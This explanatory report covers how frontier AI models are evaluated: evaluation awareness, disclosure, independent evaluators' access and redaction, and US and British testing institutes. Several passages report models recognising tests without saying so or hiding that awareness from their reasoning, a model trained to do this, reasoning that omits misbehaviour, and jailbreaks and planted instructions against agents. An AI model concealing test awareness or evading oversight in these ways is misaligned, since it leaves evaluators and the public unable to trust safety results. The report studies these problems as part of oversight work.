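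Evaluators can also look for signs of awareness in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's system card, 6.5% of the model's turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while another 9.4% were unclear. Reading only the text would have missed about 86% of the turns with clear signs, but checking the activations also missed most of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test.

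Donnelly and colleagues tested how reliable such methods are. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep any mention of this out of its reasoning. They could then check the internal methods against the symbol. They tried three families of methods, including ten versions of one and 22 of another, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

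This result is probably compatible with *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), although the two seem to conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that evaluation awareness could be detected in the activations of all six open-weight models in the study. The best detector for each model scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that scores a little above 0.7 can show that a model carries some information about being tested and still be wrong in many individual cases. It may also be easier to detect that a prompt comes from a test than to detect that the model has recognised it as one.

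The Network asks evaluators to report any statements in a model's output that it is being tested, and to discuss how this awareness might affect the results. It also warns that the absence of such statements does not rule out awareness. A standard could go further and require developers to disclose whether training shaped the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning tests or cheating, the model may learn to omit these mentions without changing what it does, which would falsely reassure testers who read the reasoning.

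Disclosure alone would not make the reasoning trustworthy. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet the reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than it did in earlier models. Astra also became better during training at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its output. This problem, like sandbagging, has no accepted remedy. Until it has one, a standard should not let a developer treat the lack of such a statement as evidence that the model mistook the test for real use. A developer that relies on good behaviour in tests should also have to show that the behaviour continues after release.

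## What must evaluators disclose, and what access and independence do they need?

Many of the mistakes that spoil a test, such as a tight token budget, leaked questions or a lenient AI grader, do not show in the score. Outsiders can find them only if the evaluators publish how they ran the test, ideally in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. But publishing every detail of a test of dangerous abilities could help attackers, because the details may include questions about making weapons, the correct answers, and the prompts that got past a model's safeguards.

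### What to publish and what to hold back

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance written in 2026 for a series by members of the Network, makes maximum transparency the default but allows exceptions. Evaluators should always state the test's purpose and the kind of use it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The institute expects more disclosure where a system could do more harm.

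It lists three things to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, lessons from attacks on safeguards that would help a malicious user, and test questions that could end up in training data. How much to disclose also depends on who receives it. A developer may need every detail of a weakness to fix it, and a government institute can receive sensitive material under controls, while the public gets a general description. If a dataset must stay secret, its owners should still publish how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples.

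Evaluators still disagree about how many questions to hide. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* suggested publishing some and hiding others. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that hiding a small share achieves little, because a developer could use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

Under any such scheme, the public must take more on trust as the tested ability becomes more dangerous. Whether that trust is justified then depends largely on who sees the secret part and what they may say about it.

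### A checklist for biology and chemistry

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28.

| Category | What the developer should report |
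|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The ability and threat model concerned; which results would establish or rule out the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; their format and scoring; how the grading criteria came about and who checked them. For human graders: who they were, how they worked, how far they agreed. For an AI grader: which model, how it graded, whether anyone compared it with other graders |
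| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; which safeguards were on, and any adjustment for them; the elicitation techniques in detail |
| Performance (3) | Representative scores, such as the mean; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | With a human baseline: who took part, their scores and any differences from the AI's test, and how testers drew out their best work. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison |
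| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would prove it wrong, and whether the developer said so beforehand; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

The last category is the most unusual because developers rarely volunteer that their staff disagreed about a result or had only two days to consider it. Either fact would change how much weight an outsider gave the conclusion.

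STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, recommends attestation for details too dangerous to publish. The developer gives the details to an independent third party, such as a safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy the standard by fully describing a poor test.

### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled the differences. They also invited the companies to object.

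At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria counted, but the reporting on individual tests met far fewer. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest counts for a single test were 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong.

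Some omissions changed how the results looked. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggested no progress. When the test's makers ran the version they recommend, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The makers published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so this was not concealment, but the report did not explain how the easier format might affect the result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Against published human scores, Gemini beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

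Reed and colleagues had all helped to write STREAM, and the companies published these reports before it existed, so the totals are a harsh measure of the companies. The virology example doesn't depend on the scoring scheme, and it shows how one missing detail can hide an increase in a dangerous ability.

### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator who vouches for secret evidence must be able to examine it properly. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for third-party evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) has similar requirements. Two of them are expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which it takes to mean holding no equity in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. Clubic's *Six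 évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the other two as access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

Time is often the scarcest of these. Apollo had three days with Astra. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. One answered more than three weeks, and another more than two weeks. Three weeks can be enough for a narrow question. METR's *Updates* record two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers attacked the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities each time.

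Evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards, and they also need the version customers will use so that they can test the safeguards. Developers can provide sensitive access when they choose to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

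Information about training is harder to get. Independent auditors typically see only what any paying customer can, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article on a proposal for common audit principles. With that access, they can't tell whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data, or whether the developer penalised the model for mentioning tests.

Publication terms range from letting evaluators publish without needing the company's permission to having the company review the report and publish it itself. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause can amount to a veto, because most of what an evaluator learns inside a company is confidential.

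### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. But according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations on 5 October, though Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

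| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Apollo: whether models covertly work against their developers. METR: misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: the models' internal workings |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; for Apollo, also what OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
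| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved; it may propose others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Veto | None over findings | OpenAI says it seeks none over full reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
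| Timing of publication | METR had asked developers to allow timely publication | Goodfire will publish findings as its work goes on; Apollo will publish two reports |
| Payment | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee; OpenAI has offered outside assessors funding or subsidised computing |

The Anthropic terms come mainly from Clubic and from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The fullest account of OpenAI's terms is Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical commentary that quotes the company and the assessors at length. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds the grounds for withholding information from Apollo. The remark about funding or computing comes from Stan Ventures, a marketing site, and concerns OpenAI's outside assessors in general.

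The Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements differ most in scope. METR can examine how Anthropic behaves as a company, whereas, as Mowshowitz points out, none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI but got one training run. The OpenAI assessments are also short. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes Goodfire look more like a contractor than an auditor.

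Contact with staff matters because employees know where the problems are. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, although it can say when OpenAI has declined. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over information shared during an outside safety collaboration, and fears that this will make others cautious. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

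Anthropic's terms are better, but so far only METR has them. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

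### Redaction in practice

A right to redact can be harmless or severely damaging, depending on how it is used. METR (2026) counted five redactions in its March review of an Anthropic risk report and judged that publishing the redacted text would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic describes this project as separate from its embedded evaluators. By November, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially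 sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

That could well be true, but the company that decided on the redactions also had the commercial interest. METR still reached unwelcome conclusions despite the redactions. It reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The redactions left outsiders unable to check whether METR was right.

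One remedy, suggested by STREAM's attestation rule, would be for a government institute to read the unredacted report and state publicly whether each redaction was justified and whether the conclusions still follow. The US institute, which already has testing agreements with developers, would be one candidate.

### Can an invited or paid evaluator be independent?

Sceptics point out that the company chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting the ones it dislikes. An evaluator who needs next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even without being asked. Refusing payment only partly solves this. METR is funded by donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies provide it with access and tokens (free use of their models). Without access, METR could do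 little of its work.

Anthropic requires that evaluators not depend on it financially, which is hard to reconcile with its deal with Accenture, a consulting firm. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

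The usual defense of paid evaluators, that investors rely on financial audits even though companies pay for them, holds only where evaluators face rules like those for auditors, and AI evaluators face almost none. Listed companies must have an audit. In the United States, a committee of the board hires the auditor, a public body inspects the auditor's work, and auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Congress added or tightened these rules in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it.

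Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. American national banks pay the fees that fund their own supervisor, so funding from the examined company need not compromise an examination. But Anthropic, unlike the banks, can choose its evaluators, withhold records from them and end their visit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adds that banks get teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice, whereas six people at a frontier developer will struggle to read everything.

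METR is freer to publish its findings than a bank examiner, whose findings are mostly confidential. But the examiner's agency can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish, so redaction weakens METR far more than confidentiality weakens a bank regulator.

Invited evaluators can be independent. METR published conclusions that were awkward for its host just before the host's stock-market launch. But METR is a well-funded nonprofit with a reputation to protect, so its example is weak evidence about firms that live on fees. The powers to select, dismiss and withhold seem to matter more than the payment. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* describes a general standard for assurance work that allows a regulator, instead of the company under examination, to commission the examination. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pay into a common fund,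 perhaps started by the Frontier Model Forum, so that evaluators would not depend on a single client. The fund would do less about selection unless it also assigned the evaluators, and developers would have to give up control of it.

Some evaluation work may suit a developer's own employees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that existing checks cover a developer's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. It proposes internal auditors who report directly to the board. These auditors could see confidential information with less risk of leaks, but they would still be employees of the company they audit. They would be most useful to an outside evaluator who could read their reports.

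### Qualifications, accreditation and liability

Frontier AI evaluators have no equivalent of the licence held by an accountant who signs a company's audit, which requires passing examinations and can be taken away. A qualification for evaluators would have to cover statistics, elicitation and at least one dangerous subject, and few people know all three. It should also cover security, because evaluators will become more attractive targets as developers share more with them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

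To accredit an evaluation organisation, an outside body would check its methods, security and finances, much as accreditation bodies check testing laboratories in other industries. The body could also give evaluators a model with a deliberately hidden ability and see who finds it, which would be better evidence of competence than paperwork. Strict entry rules could leave very few evaluators, however. There are already so few that METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic keeps its model architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. One measure discussed in the autumn negotiations would have barred evaluators inside one developer from working at another at the same time.

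It is also not settled who would pay if an evaluator carelessly cleared a model that then caused a disaster. Liability would encourage care, but it could also lead evaluators to hedge their findings excessively or turn down the riskiest models. METR's $71 million would cover about 7% of California's $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe, and insurance might cover some of the rest. For a small nonprofit, losing its accreditation would probably be a more realistic penalty than damages it couldn't pay.

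## How has the United States' institute approached standards?

No US government body licenses evaluators of frontier AI or approves their methods. The closest equivalent is a small unit inside NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST has almost no power to compel companies, which mostly follow its measurement methods because customers and regulators accept them.

The Biden administration put its new AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023. This made sense for standards, because writing a good method for measuring a dangerous ability requires having tried to measure one. It also meant that the institute could test models and publish advice but could not stop a model's release.

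### A new name and new tasks

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But CAISI continued to evaluate models for risks in hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

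The institute also gained tasks more related to rivalry between countries. The US Department of Commerce told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. The institute therefore has the job of promoting American industry as well as measuring AI models, which is worth remembering when reading its comparisons of American and Chinese models.

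In autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute's mission as concentrating on "demonstrable risks" and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. Even so, ExecutiveGov reported that in October the institute and two security agencies issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' rules during training or testing.

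### Drafts, comments and test results

The institute usually develops standards slowly and openly. Its staff draft a guideline, publish it for comment and revise it. So far this process has produced more drafts than finished guidelines. Its guides on misuse risk, automated benchmarks and uplift studies all still seem to be drafts.

The institute bases much of its guidance on its own testing. For example, it developed its advice on preventing cheating by searching the logs of its earlier agent tests. Few committees have thousands of transcripts to search, so this is probably the institute's main advantage over them.

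Industry contributes partly through a consortium that NIST set up in 2024. It had about 200 members at first and about 280 by May 2026. NIST then dropped the word "safety" from its name and announced six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security. The consortium accepts suitable new members on a first-come, first-served basis. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders can read the draft guidelines but can't tell what the consortium adds to them.

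*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) summarises CAISI's other standards work in 2026. CAISI started an initiative on secure and compatible AI agents. With OpenMined, a nonprofit, it began developing ways to evaluate AI while keeping the data confidential, which could help with the problem of secret test questions. It also agreed to work on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. That partnership could matter because a voluntary method becomes compulsory for a supplier once a buyer writes it into a contract.

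### The testing agreements

CAISI gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters for weapons because the most realistic questions may be secret. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

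This arrangement does not require a developer that gets a worrying result to change anything. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements".

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website by 11 May. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

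### What the DeepSeek evaluations measured

Some of CAISI's most detailed public evaluations are of Chinese models that anyone can download, which it can test without an agreement with their developers. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

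| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | Best US model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost at similar performance | One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model |
| Agents following malicious instructions planted to derail them | 12 times as likely with DeepSeek's most secure model as with US frontier models |
| Answering openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards) | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for US models |
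| Repeating misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as often as US models |

Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* picked out the report's phrase "adversary AI". The framing doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the choice of comparison models is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. The cost finding is much weaker because it relies on a single American model. The 12-fold ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which NIST left out of its announcement.

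A more basic limitation for catastrophic risk is that none of the evaluation's headline findings is about biological or chemical weapons. The jailbreak result also matters less than it seems to, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing requests. The harm a determined attacker could do with DeepSeek depends mainly on its abilities, and CAISI found that these were behind those of American models. The evaluation is most useful to businesses choosing a model, or to officials worried about which country's models businesses choose.

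CAISI's next major DeepSeek report, in May 2026, was better designed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains that CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look worst. The benchmarks included a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

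CAISI combined the benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as one might for students and exam questions. On the resulting scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

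CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report had suggested about two. The difference came largely from tests DeepSeek had not reported. On the private programming test, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, while on a well-known set of science questions they scored 90% and 96%.

The result on cost had reversed since 2025, with DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published this even though it is charged with promoting American dominance, which is some evidence that its testers report what they find.

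The eight-month gap still depends on how CAISI ran the tests. It capped agent tasks at 500,000 to 1 million "weighted" tokens. These caps look low beside the 2.5 million tokens that Britain's AISI treats as a small budget, though CAISI's weighting may make the figures hard to compare. CAISI acknowledges that its token budget is one likely reason its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. If newer American models make better use of extra tokens, as AISI found new models do in hacking tests, a larger budget could widen the gap.

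### The order of June 2026

By spring 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out serious cyberattacks, and security officials wanted more say over releases. On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that set up a second testing process largely outside CAISI.

Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create it. They were to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the head of the NSA would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then ask whether its model was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators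 could strengthen their defences first.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence or permit for new models. NIST's role is to be consulted. The order also covers only hacking, so it leaves biological weapons and loss of control to CAISI's older agreements. The order provides for a threshold, but crossing it does not trigger a required safeguard or a halt.

Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order as an important step. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but said the administration was having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled". The Brennan Center, a policy institute, questioned whether CISA could do the work assigned to it, since the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third.

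In August the White House showed companies a draft of the framework and said it had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents, but the administration declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

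There is a good case for keeping the test questions classified, but a much weaker one for classifying the procedure, the kinds of ability tested and how officials decide. Publishing those would do little to help attackers and would let outside researchers find mistakes.

### The halt to publishing

Soon after the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect, according to the Journal's sources. Some officials resented this and thought the order had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

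Members of both parties objected. Republican Senator Budd asked the White House in a public letter to let CAISI publish where possible. In August, Democratic Congressman Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

The halt does not seem to have been total. NIST's site lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. The institute has also continued to issue guidelines. The main loss to the public is the results of tests on particular models, which outsiders would need to judge whether the guidelines work.

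### Expertise without money or authority

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the best-developed criticism of the American approach. It argues that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but lacks money, authority and influence.

CAISI is short of money. It had about $15 million for 2026, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times as much, and Hindustan Times reports that outside experts consider CAISI underfunded by international standards. For scale, the Boston laboratory trial with beginners would have taken about an eighth of CAISI's budget for the year.

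Neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on CAISI's findings. No law permanently establishes CAISI, although bills in Congress would do so.

CAISI's influence is harder to judge, but the events of June 2026 suggest it may be limited. The government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and that the test results had little effect on it.

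Transformer also notes that the companies' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's institute and none found by CAISI. This is weaker evidence, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately and companies choose whom to credit.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took over. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes two views of the change, which could both be right. Critics fear that the White House could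 alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

### The government's case for a light approach

The administration argues that the United States leads in AI because it has not burdened developers with regulation. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whichever agency ran it. Delay also harms security. The June order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence, and a long review would keep new models from these organisations too.

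Voluntary testing has also achieved a good deal. Five leading developers gave CAISI access to their models without any law requiring it. A fixed test for hacking ability, set in law, would have been out of date within months.

These are reasonable arguments against licences and long delays, but they do not justify a small testing budget or unpublished results. The light approach also did not spare the industry from intervention, as Anthropic found in June. Without a public standard for which results would lead to restrictions, a developer had little way to predict or prepare for them.

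### The White House Accord

In September the administration turned to the companies themselves. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

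- controls inside the company to monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
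- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no legal duty, though it says that turning the measures into law may make sense over time.

The layers resemble how large companies manage financial risk, and they would fill a gap if the companies carried them out well. But they mostly establish who checks, with little detail on what counts as passing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if those controls were designed to do very little.

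On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team; hire the external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place; aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

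The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December but have until the end of January to settle the minimum standards, so an auditor may have to agree to the job before knowing which standards it will check against.

### Who is writing the minimum standards?

The public evidence suggests that the companies are setting the standards. Under the Accord, the signatories are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The White House refers to "minimum internal standards," which leaves open whether the companies will share one set or each write their own. Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*, drawing on AP's reporting, adds that the administration has not explained how it will supervise compliance.

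Published accounts of the Accord and the December meeting describe no role for NIST's institute. It may be advising privately, and its mission includes helping industry develop voluntary standards. Its drafts on misuse risk, benchmarks and uplift studies could provide much of a common minimum for testing, but the Accord, as reported, does not commit the companies to using them.

Rival companies that write rules together also run a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. An open process run by NIST might be easier to defend, because other companies and outside experts could take part.

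Another government group could still work on standards. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with three other officials, none of them from NIST. Its work is supposed to include standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. It has 120 days to report. If that period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' minimum standards are due.

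## How have Britain, China and other countries approached evaluation standards?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), like its American counterpart, has no power to compel developers to do anything. It has far more money than the American institute, about £66 million a year according to *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint. It began by testing models, and most of its advice on how others should test came later, from that work.

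### Britain tested first

AISI was testing unreleased models by February 2024, three months after its launch. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported at the time that the institute would not publish detailed methods or results because of the risk of manipulation, presumably by developers training their models to pass the tests.

In October, AISI published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes three tiers of testing. A worrying or surprising result at one tier leads testers to the next.

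| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

Running all three tiers in turn could take more than a month, which is longer than companies usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. The scheme also relies on the quick tests, because if they miss a dangerous ability, nobody runs the slower ones. AISI was aware of this and listed as an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from a higher one.

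AISI tied its tests to particular routes to harm. For example, it suggested representing an inexperienced attacker with prompts recorded from real beginners. It also found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area did not rule out a high score in another. In the long term, it aimed to attach a set of tests to each capability threshold and decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. This would link thresholds to test scores, which the biology thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not do. AISI does not seem to have published such a set of thresholds since.

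AISI thought the science was too new for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe. It saw independent tests as a check on companies' claims and a way to find weaknesses that developers could fix.

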